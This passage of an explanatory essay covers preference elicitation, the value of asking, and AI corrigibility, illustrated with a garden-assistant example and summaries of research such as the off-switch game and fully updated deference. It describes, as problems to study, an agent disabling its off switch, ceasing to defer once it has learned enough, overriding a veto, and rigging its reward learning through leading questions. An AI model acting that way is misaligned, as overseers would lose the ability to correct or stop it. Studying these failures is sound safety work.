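| The owner's values | Sprays if she cares little, weeds if she cares a lot | 0.7 × 9.6 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.52 | 1.20 |
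| Whether the spray drifts | Sprays if it stays on the bed, weeds if it drifts | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.20 | 1.88 |
| Both | Weeds only if the spray drifts and she cares a lot | 0.80 × 10 + 0.14 × 8 + 0.06 × 6 = 9.48 | 2.16 |

(The second row assumes the version of the example with two world models.)

The two separate values add up to 3.08, but learning both is worth only 2.16, because either answer helps to prevent the same disaster. Once the assistant knows about the drift, learning her values adds just 0.28 on average. The variance showed the opposite pattern, since learning her values reduced it more if the assistant already knew the wind. An answer has value only when it might change what the assistant does, so it can remove much uncertainty and still be worth little.

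Asking is worthwhile when the value of the answer exceeds its cost. Suppose that interrupting the owner costs 0.5 points and checking the weathervane costs 0.1. If the assistant always does both, it ends up with 9.48 − 0.6 = 8.88. It does better by checking the weathervane first and interrupting her only if the spray will drift. Her answer is then worth 1.4, because spraying gains 2 points over weeding if she turns out to care little, which has probability 0.7. This plan is worth

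0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (7.4 − 0.5) − 0.1 = 9.28.

Free information never lowers expected value for an agent that maximizes it, since the agent can ignore the information. The assistant that would have accepted a loss to avoid seeing a weather forecast was using a different decision rule.

A reliable answer about her values also solves the problem of scale, because the assistant then needs only one utility function. But the scale still affects whether the assistant asks. If we multiply the frog-lover's utilities by *k*, asking is worth 1.2*k* as long as the assistant would otherwise spray. The equal-range method sets *k* = 0.25, so asking is worth only 0.30.

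### Unreliable answers

People misread questions and misjudge their own feelings. Boutilier allows for this by assigning a probability, Pr(*r* | *q*, *u*), to each response *r* to a question *q* under each utility function *u*. After response *r*, the posterior P(*u* | *r*) is proportional to Pr(*r* | *q*, *u*) × P(*u*).

Suppose the assistant asks its owner a standard gamble question, whether she would rather have a half-clean bed for certain or a clean bed with a 50% chance of dead frogs. The half-clean bed is worth 6 to her. The gamble is worth 9 if she cares little about the frogs and −10 if she cares a lot. Either kind of owner gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.

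She refuses the gamble with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. If she refuses, the probability that she cares a lot rises to 0.27/0.34 = 0.79, and the assistant weeds. If she accepts, that probability falls to 0.03/0.66 = 0.045, and spraying is worth 9.25. If the assistant asks first, the expected value is 0.34 × 6 + 0.66 × 9.25 = 8.15, so the question is worth 0.83 instead of 1.20.

If her error rate is *e*, asking is worth 1.2 − 3.72*e*, which reaches zero when *e* is about 32%. Above that rate, the assistant will spray no matter what she replies, so it shouldn't ask.

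Chajewska and colleagues point out that people answer questions about gambles most reliably when the probability is far from the point where they are indifferent. If a frog-lover is indifferent between taking and refusing a gamble with a 10% chance of dead frogs, she would find a question about a 50% chance easy and one about an 11% chance hard.

### Planning a series of questions

One answer is rarely enough when there are dozens of outcomes. Chajewska and colleagues built a program for prenatal testing that chooses the question with the highest value of information each time, and stops asking once the expected loss from its current recommendation falls below a set threshold.

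The expected loss is how far the recommendation falls short of the best one for the patient, averaged over the utility functions she might have. In the garden example it is 0.3 × 4 = 1.20, which is also the value of learning the owner's utility function exactly. No series of questions about her values can be worth more than that. If a designer sets the threshold at the utility lost by asking one question, the program will therefore stop only when further questions aren't worth asking.

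Chajewska and colleagues tested the program on the utilities of 51 pregnant women, estimating the prior from four fifths of them and advising the rest. With a loose threshold, it asked an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the woman's age, and its advice was 0.01 to 0.04 worse than the best advice on a scale from 0 to 1. A stricter threshold raised the average to 5.9 to 9.0 questions and reduced the largest single loss from 0.28 to 0.087. The program usually overestimated the loss from stopping, so it rarely stopped too soon on these data.

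Its weakness is that it scores each question as though it were the last. Suppose the garden owner answers wrongly 35% of the time. One answer can't change the assistant's choice, so it is worth nothing. But if her answers to two different questions both suggest that she loves frogs, and her errors are independent, the probability that she does rises to 0.60 and the assistant should weed. The pair of questions is worth 0.20, but an assistant that looks only one question ahead will never ask the first.

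Boutilier gives a cleaner example. Six outcomes are arranged in a ring. The user likes two neighbouring outcomes, worth about 0.95 each, and dislikes the other four, worth about 0.05 each. Six decisions each give an even chance of two neighbouring outcomes, and a seventh guarantees a safe outcome worth about 0.75. If the system learns that the user likes a particular outcome, two pairs of liked outcomes remain possible, and the best gamble is worth (0.95 + 0.50)/2 = 0.725. The safe decision is still better, so no single question has any value.

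Yet at most three accurate answers would identify the pair and raise the result by 0.20, to 0.95. Each question subtracts 0.02, so asking all three would subtract only 0.06. A system that asks only when the next answer by itself would gain more than the question subtracts takes the safe option without asking. The stopping rule of Chajewska and colleagues would detect the expected loss of 0.20, but their program would have no basis for choosing a question because every question scores zero.

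Boutilier therefore treats the whole interview as a partially observable Markov decision process, a decision process in which the agent can't see the current state directly. The hidden state is the user's utility function, which never changes. The agent can ask a question, which costs something and updates its beliefs, or make a decision, which ends the process. If *P* is the current belief and *P<sub>r</sub>* the belief after response *r*, the value of *P* is the larger of

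- the highest expected utility of any decision under *P*, and
- the highest value, over all questions *q*, of −*c*(*q*) + γ × Σ Pr(*r* | *q*, *P*) × V(*P<sub>r</sub>*), where *c*(*q*) is the cost of the question.

The agent calculates the value of its current belief partly from the value of the beliefs it may hold later, so the value of asking a question includes the value of any further questions it makes worthwhile. The agent plans over its own future beliefs, as in a Bayes-adaptive process, but here those beliefs are about human values.

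Solving this exactly is impractical for most problems, because there are infinitely many possible beliefs. Boutilier's approximate method needed over three hours of preparation for a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, but could then choose each question in hundredths of a second. It asked few questions, but sometimes looped or asked about things that were already known well enough.

### Why uncertainty alone does not make an agent careful

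An agent that is unsure what people want may still act without hesitation if it cannot learn more. Suppose the garden's owner has moved abroad and will never comment on the garden again. The assistant still gives a probability of 0.3 to her caring a lot about the frogs, and nothing it sees will change that. It can therefore average the two utility functions, which gives a clean bed with dead frogs a value of −3.4. It sprays immediately, as it would if it knew for certain that she valued that outcome at −3.4.

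Now suppose she will be home at noon and can tell the assistant how she feels. Waiting for her is worth 1.20, so the assistant waits if the loss from the delay is smaller than that. Its uncertainty is the same in both cases, but it holds back only when it expects to learn something.

When the spray is sure to drift, the assistant weeds because dead frogs are bad on average, even though its owner would probably have preferred the spray. This averaging can look like caution, but an assistant that was certain of the −3.4 would also weed.

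The usual measure of expected learning is expected information gain, the average distance between the agent's present beliefs and its later ones. It can help determine whether an agent has any reason to wait, but it is a poor guide to what the agent should find out. An accurate answer about the owner's values would give the assistant 0.88 bits of information and checking the weathervane would give 0.72, yet checking the weathervane is worth more. Learning whether she prefers roses or tulips could give a full bit and be worth nothing.

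The assistant also can't expect to gain more than 0.88 bits over its whole life about whether she cares a lot, because that is all the uncertainty it started with. One answer with a 10% error rate gives 0.46 bits on average. The amount it expects to learn must eventually dwindle, and from then on it acts on whatever average it has reached.

This is harmless if the assistant has learned enough by then to choose well. It doesn't need to discover the owner's ideal weeding schedule, as long as it weeds fairly regularly and spares any frogs she loves. But this is dangerous if learning stopped because the evidence couldn't separate the remaining hypotheses. An assistant stuck at a 20% probability that its owner wants the opposite of what she seems to want gains nothing by waiting. Giving an agent a broader prior over utility functions won't make it more careful unless it also has a way to narrow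 that prior.

### What an agent can check and what it cannot

An agent can often investigate either the world or human values, but not both. A program that learns to treat patients from hospital records can't try out new treatments, but it can ask doctors which of two courses of treatment looks better.

Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, designed a method for this situation called Sim-OPRL. It starts by fitting several models of how the environment behaves to the recorded data. It then chooses each question as follows:

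1. Fit several reward models to the expert's answers so far.
2. For each reward model, find the policy that does best in the learned environment, with a penalty wherever the environment models disagree.
3. Simulate these policies, and ask the expert to compare the two simulated courses of events on which the reward models' predictions differ most.

Sim-OPRL is thus pessimistic about the environment and seeks out uncertainty about rewards. When the questions run out, it turns pessimistic about rewards as well. The final policy maximizes

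predicted reward − λ<sub>R</sub> × reward disagreement − λ<sub>T</sub> × environment disagreement,

where the two λs set how strong the penalties are. Disagreement about rewards was a reason to investigate while the expert was available, and becomes a reason for caution afterwards.

The table compares how many answers each of three methods needed to score within 20 points of the best possible policy on a 100-point scale. The older method asks about pairs of recorded events on which the reward models disagree most. The last column shows results for an optimistic method that was allowed to act in the real task.

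| Simulated task | Older method | Sim-OPRL | Method with access to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small test problem | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Grid world | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four connected rooms | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| Running robot | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Treating sepsis | 642 | 225 | 75 |

The older method uses questions to learn the reward function in general. Sim-OPRL limits questions to policies that might turn out to be best, so fewer are wasted on events that don't matter to the decision because no good policy would lead to them.

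Poor knowledge of the world makes questions about values less useful. Pace and colleagues show that if imperfect environment models alone reduce performance by ε<sub>T</sub> points, the number of answers needed to come within ε points of the best policy grows in proportion to 1/(ε − ε<sub>T</sub>)². If the target is to come within 20 points, raising the loss from the models from 0 to 10 quadruples the number of questions. Removing pessimism about the environment also worsened results on their small test problem.

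An agent that can experiment should take the opposite attitude. The assistant with the untested spray guard did better by trying it first, because one use would show whether it was worth keeping.

An assistant that optimistically assumes the guard works will find out after one spraying if it is wrong. One that assumes the guard is useless will never try it, and so never find out. But an optimistic agent can correct its mistakes only if it can observe them. If the assistant couldn't see where the spray went, it would go on using a useless guard indefinitely.

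Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, apply this reasoning to a simulated robot arm that learns jobs such as opening doors from comparisons between its own attempts. The arm can move freely and see what happens. Their planner imagines many sequences of actions and scores each one by

predicted reward + λ<sub>r</sub> × reward uncertainty + λ<sub>d</sub> × environment uncertainty,

plus an estimate of the value of everything after the planning horizon, with a bonus for the uncertainty in that too. It carries out the first action of the best sequence and plans again. When it asks for a comparison, it favours attempts that look good but have uncertain rewards. Once it has used up its questions, it stops planning in this way and follows the policy it has learned.

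Across ten tasks, the full method had an average success rate of 76.1% during training, compared with 62.6% without any of the bonuses and about 61% for two earlier methods.

| Version | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 76.1% |
| No bonus for uncertain rewards | 75.5% |
| No bonus for uncertain long-term value | 74.3% |
| No bonus for uncertain environment | 69.8% |
| Ordinary choice of comparisons | 69.3% |

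The robot gained a lot from exploring actions whose effects it couldn't predict, and from choosing its comparisons well. It gained almost nothing from a planning bonus for uncertain rewards. That makes sense, because the robot can learn what an action does by moving its arm, but it needs an answer to learn what the action is worth. The results varied considerably between runs, and some reduced versions of the method beat the full version on particular tasks. A program that knew the true reward supplied the answers, so Nabail and colleagues didn't test how well the method works when people answer inconsistently.

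How much harm an experiment could do matters as much as whether the agent can run it. A simulated arm that drops a hammer does no damage, but an assistant that sprays to find out whether the spray drifts may kill the frogs, so it could test with plain water first. In *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025) restrict which experiments the agent can run when some are dangerous. Their agent first studies an expert's demonstrations, then experiments and asks for comparisons only within a set of policies close to the expert's. The radius of that set shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of demonstrations, so four times as many demonstrations halve it. The method's guarantee depends on the expert being good.

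An exact Bayes-adaptive planner with the right prior would need neither the bonuses nor the penalties. Designers use them as substitutes that take less computation. The penalties also protect against plans that look good only because the learned models are wrong.

### How language-model assistants decide to ask

A request to "book a flight to London" leaves out the budget, the departure time and how the user feels about layovers. Whether an assistant should ask about these depends on how much a mistake would matter, as well as on how sure it is of the user's wishes. An assistant that is 70% sure should act if a mistake would hardly matter, but not if it would cost the user a thousand dollars. Many assistants ignore this difference and ask questions until their confidence passes a fixed threshold.

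*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the threshold with the calculation used in the garden. A language model assigns probabilities to the user's possible intentions, predicts how the user would answer each of several closed questions, and estimates how each answer would change those probabilities. It asks the question with the highest value after subtracting a fixed penalty for asking, and acts if no question's value exceeds the penalty. In tests that included guessing animals, diagnosing diseases, recommending flights and shopping online, the method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives to each task.

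The method did worse when the penalty for asking was high. In a mixture of the animal and disease tasks, it scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 per question, against 3.65 for the best alternative. With a penalty of 0.10 it scored 1.38 against 2.28, and with 0.20 it scored −0.96, when never asking would have scored 0. An agent with accurate beliefs wouldn't lower its average score by asking, so the model must have overestimated the value of its questions. Some of this may be the optimizer's curse again, since the method picks the question with the highest estimated value. Dong and colleagues also found the model's probabilities less reliable for diseases, where a correct answer scored ten times as much.

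Users can also correct an assistant after it has acted, which may be less trouble than answering a question beforehand. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, include this in their method, REVOIR. It compares the value of asking and then acting with the value of acting now and perhaps receiving a correction. When they let simulated users correct its answers to ambiguous questions, REVOIR asked less and needed fewer questions and corrections in total. The other methods they compared needed more. (The advantage of acting first depends on the mistake being reversible. A garden owner who comes home to a half-clean bed can still ask for the spray, but nobody can give her back her frogs.)

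Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks in which the user had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56% of new users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask good questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. When REVOIR had examples of other users' preferences, it also scored about six percentage points higher than an assistant that always asked. Without those examples, the two scored about the same, though REVOIR asked an eleventh as many questions. Much of the lead therefore came from having a good prior.

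A version of REVOIR that chose questions by information gain answered the ambiguous questions about as accurately but asked the user more questions. Ordinary reasoning models did worse. Above a low level of reasoning effort, they asked very few questions and seemed to spend the extra effort on improving their answer to their own guess about what the user meant. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used language models to play the users. Their method looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a pair of questions that are useful only together.

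People face the same choice in conversation. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) uses expected regret to explain when they ask for clarification. Expected regret is the average amount they stand to lose by acting on what they know now. For the garden assistant, it is 1.20, the same amount that a complete answer about its owner's values would be worth.

Developers give their models similar guidance in writing. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) asked them to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask questions where appropriate. It gave the example of an assistant that is told to "clean up my desktop" and mistakenly deletes all the files. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, puts more weight on judgement in situations that instructions don't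 cover, while keeping models faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples are too easy to show what a model should do in hard cases.

Anthropic trains its model Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped on its own, it most often did so to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request.

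Asking more questions on harder tasks is consistent with the value of information, since there is more to be unsure about and usually more to lose. But the number of questions doesn't show whether they were the right ones, and Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Users' reasons for interrupting Claude give some idea of what it fails to ask. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and a well-chosen question might have prevented some of those interruptions.

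## Leaving the person a veto

So far the assistant has treated its owner's answers as evidence and then made the decision itself. It could instead announce that it is about to spray and let her stop it. Offering this veto means giving up some control, because the assistant has to obey a veto but can ignore an unreliable answer.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would choose to give up that control. It starts from co-author Stuart Russell's remark that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A robot that is certain it should fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't deliver the coffee if someone switches it off.

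In the game, a robot is considering a single action that is worth *U* to a person. The person knows *U*, while the robot has only a probability distribution for it. The robot wants whatever is best for the person, and has three options:

- Act immediately and bypass the person. On average, this is worth the mean of *U*.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Announce the action and wait. The person then either allows the action or switches the robot off.

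A person who judges correctly allows the action if *U* is positive and stops it if *U* is negative, so waiting is worth the mean of max(*U*, 0), the larger of *U* and 0. Since max(*U*, 0) is always at least as large as both *U* and 0, waiting is on average at least as good as acting or switching off.

Waiting is better than acting by Pr(*U* < 0) times the average loss the person prevents, and better than switching off by Pr(*U* > 0) times the average benefit the person allows. Both differences are positive if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is 99% sure the action is good.

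These gains depend on the whole distribution of *U*. Suppose the robot's belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean 1. Waiting is worth 0.08 more than acting if the standard deviation is 1, and 1.53 more if it is 5. A robot that kept only the mean could not distinguish these cases and would have no reason to wait in either.

The person's choice must also depend on *U*. If the switch went off at random, the action would go ahead with some fixed probability *p*, and waiting would be worth *p* times the mean of *U*. That is never more than the better of acting and switching off.

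### An owner who makes mistakes

In the garden example, the assistant weeds by hand if the owner vetoes spraying, so a veto is worth 6 rather than 0. An owner who knows the 20% risk of drift and judges correctly will allow spraying if she cares little about frogs and veto it if she cares a lot. Deferring to her is therefore worth 8.52, the same as learning her values before choosing, while spraying without asking is worth 7.32.

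Suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*. An owner who cares little loses 3.6 points from a mistaken veto, and one who cares a lot loses 4 points from a mistaken approval. These mistakes lower the value of deferring to 8.52 − 3.72*e*, just as they lowered the value of asking her a question. Deferring is therefore worthwhile only if *e* is below about 0.32. If she decides by tossing a coin, deferring is worth only 6.66. If interrupting her lowers the value by 0.5 points, the threshold for *e* falls to 0.19.

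*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) also uses a fixed probability that the person acts rationally. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five summary statistics.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their model, the person allows the action with probability

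1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/β)).

A larger β here means a less reliable person, the opposite of its meaning in the earlier formula for learning from choices. If *U* is the advantage of spraying over weeding, deferring to the owner in the garden example stops being worthwhile when β reaches about 5, where either kind of owner is wrong about a third of the time.

If the robot's belief about *U* is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

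σ² × *S* − |μ| × *C*,

where *S* is the average rate at which the probability of approval rises with *U*, and *C* is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if the person overruled it at random. The first term is large when the robot is very unsure and the person's decisions closely follow *U*. A car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool has the opposite combination. It knows fairly well what it should do, and the toddler's decisions would contain little information, so it shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

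Exaggerating an agent's uncertainty can make it defer more, but can also lead it to choose worse actions when no one is there to veto them. If designers set the probability of a frog-loving owner at 0.5 instead of 0.3, the assistant will defer to someone who is wrong up to 47% of the time. But it will also value spraying at only 5.8, so it will weed when its owner is away, losing 1.32 points on average. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and exaggerating it did more damage when the robot had more options.

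### What the owner knows about the world

An owner can know exactly what she wants and still approve the wrong plan, because she may be wrong about the facts. For example, an owner who loves frogs will veto spraying only if she believes the chance of drift is above 0.1.

If she has never noticed that the spray drifts, the assistant learns nothing about her values from her approval, and deferring is worth 7.32, the same as spraying without asking. Deferring is worth 8.52 if the assistant first tells her about the 20% risk and she believes it.

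A false belief can also make deferring worse than acting. Suppose the real risk is 5% but the owner thinks it is 20%. Spraying is worth 9.9 to an owner who cares little about the frogs and 8 to one who cares a lot, with a mean of 9.33. The owner who cares a lot will veto spraying even though it is better for her than weeding, so deferring is worth only 8.73 on average.

In the original game, the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each side have private information. For example, the assistant may have checked the weathervane and know whether the spray will drift, while its owner knows her own feelings but only the general 20% risk.

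| What the assistant does | Average value |
|---|---|
| Always asks permission, without mentioning the wind | 8.52 |
| Sprays without asking if the air is still, and asks if the spray will drift | 9.48 |
| Always asks permission, and reports the wind | 9.48 |

If the assistant always asks without mentioning the wind, an owner who cares about frogs will veto spraying even on still days, when it is harmless. An assistant that can't explain itself does better by asking only when it has a reason to worry.

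In Garber and colleagues' example, an assistant helps someone delete files. The person knows whether her operating system is old or new, and the assistant knows which of the two its code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, she can't tell which code it has, so she should refuse on the old system and approve on the new one, for an average of 1. The best plan is for the assistant to run old code without asking and ask about new code, which averages 7/4. When it asks, she knows the code is new. The assistant still makes some mistakes under this plan, because it sometimes runs old code on the new system. If it could tell her which code it had, it could always ask, and the average would be 2.

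Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, it can safely decide alone. An assistant that can communicate all its information can therefore always defer without loss. When neither side has all of the other's relevant information, giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In an example with three operating systems, if the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant does best by always asking, for an average payoff of 1. Seeing the full number makes a better plan possible, in which the assistant runs one type of code without asking and the average rises to 4/3. Giving the assistant a few more messages to send can also make it defer less.

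In these cases, extra information never lowers the average payoff if both sides play as well as possible. But it can lower the payoff if the person doesn't consider what the assistant's request reveals. Even an assistant that shares her goals may then do better by keeping her less informed, which is a worrying incentive. Garber and colleagues assume one decision, free feedback and a person who otherwise chooses rationally. They leave open how often their examples occur in practice.

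### A test with many possible goals

In a longer task, people can correct an assistant by undoing some of its work. Researchers study this with assistance games, in which a person and an assistant share a reward function that only the person knows at the start. The off-switch game is a small example. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduces a much larger one, set in a version of the video game *Minecraft*. The assistant has to help a person build a house without seeing the design the person has in mind. There are over 10<sup>400</sup> possible designs, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier work. Placing or removing a block correctly earns a point, and a mistake loses one.

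Their assistant uses a neural network to predict which block the person wants in each position and what the person will do next. It then uses these predictions to search through possible futures. A standard reinforcement learning method, which had to learn prediction and action together from a noisy reward, built almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. This helped slightly, but they warn that it could give an assistant a reason to stop the person from building.

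Training required a simulated person. Models of someone who pursues the goal almost perfectly were bad at predicting real people's actions and built much too fast, so the researchers combined planning with imitation of five people they had recorded. The table shows how much work this simulated person had to do.

| Assistant | Person's building actions | House completed | Share built by the assistant |
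|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | 90.0% | – |
| Trained to imitate a human assistant | 241 | 90.4% | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 92.6% | 26.0% |

Real participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the others.

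Laidlaw and colleagues showed that an assistant can plan usefully with an enormous number of possible goals. But a misplaced block loses one point and is easy to remove, so their assistant could guess and wait for a correction with little risk.

### Steering what the agent learns

An agent that learns its goal from people may be able to influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows how this can give the agent a reason to shift what people appear to want towards something easier to satisfy.

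Suppose the garden assistant's designers give it the rule that an owner who approves of spraying cares little about frogs. If the assistant explains the risk to the frogs when it asks for approval, it expects an average value of 8.52. If it instead asks "Shall I tidy up the flower bed?", every owner will say yes. Its rule then implies that every owner cares little about frogs, which would make spraying worth 9.6, so it prefers the leading question. Spraying is actually worth 7.32 on average, because three in ten of those owners love their frogs.

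Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "unriggable" if the agent's actions can't change the reward function it expects to end up with, averaged over what it might learn. The honest question passes this test because it moves the probability of a frog-loving owner from 0.3 to either 1 or 0, and the average remains 0.3. The leading question always moves it to 0, so the rule is riggable.

They also define a stronger condition, "uninfluenceable", under which the agent can only learn about facts that its actions don't change. If *R* is a reward function, *h* the history of the agent's actions and observations, and μ a possible environment, the condition is

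P(*R* | *h*) = Σ P(*R* | μ) × P(μ | *h*), summed over all environments μ.

The agent can affect *h*, and so how much it finds out about μ, but not which μ is true. For the garden assistant, μ would include how the owner felt about frogs before the assistant spoke to her. Both kinds of owner say yes to the leading question, so her yes leaves the probability at 0.3. The assistant then values the leading question correctly at 7.32 and prefers to explain the risk.

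An unriggable process can still be manipulated. In one of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals but not the sides. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

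A simulation tested these ideas with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. Reaching a pile of money earns 10 points if the right career is banking, and reaching a stethoscope earns 1 if it is medicine. Each step subtracts 0.1. The standard agent adopts the answer of whichever parent it asks first. The other agent's goal is the career that the mother would name if the agent went straight to her. The table shows both agents' scores, judged by the mother's answer.

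| What the agent knows about the answers | Standard agent | Agent that learns the mother's view |
|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the standard agent walks to the mother and asks her, even though it already knows her answer, because its goal doesn't change until it asks. In the second, it avoids both parents and takes the money. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer.

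The second agent's goal depends on what would happen under a fixed plan, so it can't change that goal by acting differently. Designers could get the same result by telling an agent to maximize whatever reward they would have written down if they had never switched it on. But they would have to define what counts as asking, and whom to ask, before the agent starts. Armstrong and colleagues think a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. The condition also doesn't ensure that the agent learns the right thing, because an agent that finds out what its owner wants and does the opposite can satisfy it.

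### When the agent has finished learning

An agent that learns honestly may still stop deferring once it has learned enough. If *p* is the probability that the owner cares a lot about frogs, and the assistant would otherwise spray, deferring gains

4*p*(1 − *e*) − 3.6(1 − *p*)*e*.

At *p* = 0.30, this is positive for error rates up to 32%. If the owner's earlier choices have lowered *p* to 0.045, the limit is 5%, and at *p* = 0.01 it is about 1%. As the assistant becomes more certain, it stops offering a veto at lower error rates.

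*updated deference* describes the problem of fully updated deference. Designers hope an agent will let them shut it down because they know more about its ideal goal than it does, but the agent would do better to observe people until it has learned what they know and then carry on without them. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents this as an objection by MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's research organization, to the approach of Russell's group at Berkeley. *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?* calls learning people's values the easy step, since even a misaligned agent would have reasons to learn them. Designers still have to make the agent pursue those values.

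One reply is that an agent with the right values does no harm by ceasing to defer. If the owner really cares little about frogs, an assistant that sprays despite her mistaken veto leaves her 3.6 points better off. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a result by Smitha Milli and colleagues that if a person isn't perfectly rational, an agent that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that obeys them.

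But the agent may be sure of the wrong values. The owner in the earlier example loves frogs but sprayed for three years because she didn't know about the drift. The assistant that misread her choices put the probability that she loves frogs at 1 in 1,700. If she now learns about the drift and tries to stop the spraying, that assistant will let her only if it thinks she makes fewer than about one mistake in 1,500 decisions. Hadfield-Menell (2021) found in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* that errors can also last indefinitely when the agent's model leaves out something people care about.

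An agent's owner may need a veto even if the agent has the right values, because she may know something about the world that it doesn't. For example, she may have seen a gap in the hedge that lets the wind through.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two other reasons an agent might not defer. It may not value learning, or it may not be certain that it will learn people's actual preferences. For example, the cautious assistant that would have paid to avoid a weather forecast doesn't always value learning. Removing the agent's uncertainty doesn't help, since *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that uncertainty is necessary for deference when people's rationality is limited.

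Designers could instead make deference a goal in its own right. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five goals in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. Their weights ensure that no gain on the task can make up for failing to defer. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game the agent will always wait for permission when it can, regardless of what the agent and the person each know or how often the person makes mistakes.

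Learning more about its owner wouldn't weaken such an agent's reason to wait. But in the garden it would defer even to an owner who decides by tossing a coin, and get 6.66 instead of 7.32. Nayebi also proves that an agent can meet these standards of deference and still leave people worse off on average. To rule this out, Nayebi has to assume that switching the agent off does no harm on average, and that people always switch it off when they expect that to be better than letting it act.

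## When the true values are missing from the list

Every method so far has relied on a list of possible utility functions that includes the owner's own. Designers write that list, and they will probably leave something out. A utility function left off the list starts with a probability of zero, and it stays at zero because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it. Statisticians use the term misspecification for cases where none of the hypotheses under consideration is true.

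The garden now has a new owner, who keeps bees. Weedkiller on the flowers poisons the bees regardless of the wind, so spraying is worth −30 to her. She doesn't care about frogs. The assistant's list still has only two utility functions, one for an owner who cares little about frogs and one for an owner who cares a lot.

On three breezy days, the assistant watches her weed by hand. It assumes that she knows about the 20% risk of drift and takes her best option 90% of the time. Each observation multiplies the odds that she loves frogs by nine, so the probability rises from 0.30 to 0.997 over the three days. On a later day without wind, spraying scores 10 and weeding scores 6 under both listed functions, so the assistant sprays and kills her bees.

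The assistant's arithmetic was correct, and so was its estimate of how often its owner errs. (The assistant that misread three years of spraying, by contrast, had made a false assumption about its owner's beliefs.) As evidence accumulates, Bayes' rule moves probability towards whichever listed hypothesis best predicts that evidence. On breezy days, a love of frogs predicts this owner's behaviour as well as a love of bees does.

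Statisticians have long been wary of choosing among a short list of models in this way. The Cambridge Machine Learning Group (2021) says the method doesn't work in practice, and cites a 1995 review by Kass and Raftery, who thought the method's main weakness was its sensitivity to the models' assumptions and the choice of priors.

### Signs of a missing hypothesis

The beekeeper might veto the spray on a still day. Each kind of owner on the list would approve it with probability 0.9, so the veto has probability 0.1 under both hypotheses. Bayes' rule compares these hypotheses only with each other, so the veto leaves their probabilities unchanged. The assistant will conclude that she vetoed the spray by mistake.

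To notice the problem, the assistant has to check how well the whole list predicted what happened. One way is to add a catch-all hypothesis, "something else", under which the owner is equally likely to make either choice, and give it a starting probability of 1%. That probability rises to about 5% after one surprising veto and 56% after three. The assistant can't plan with the catch-all, because it contains no information about what the owner wants, but its rising probability is a reason to stop and ask her an open question, such as why she keeps refusing.

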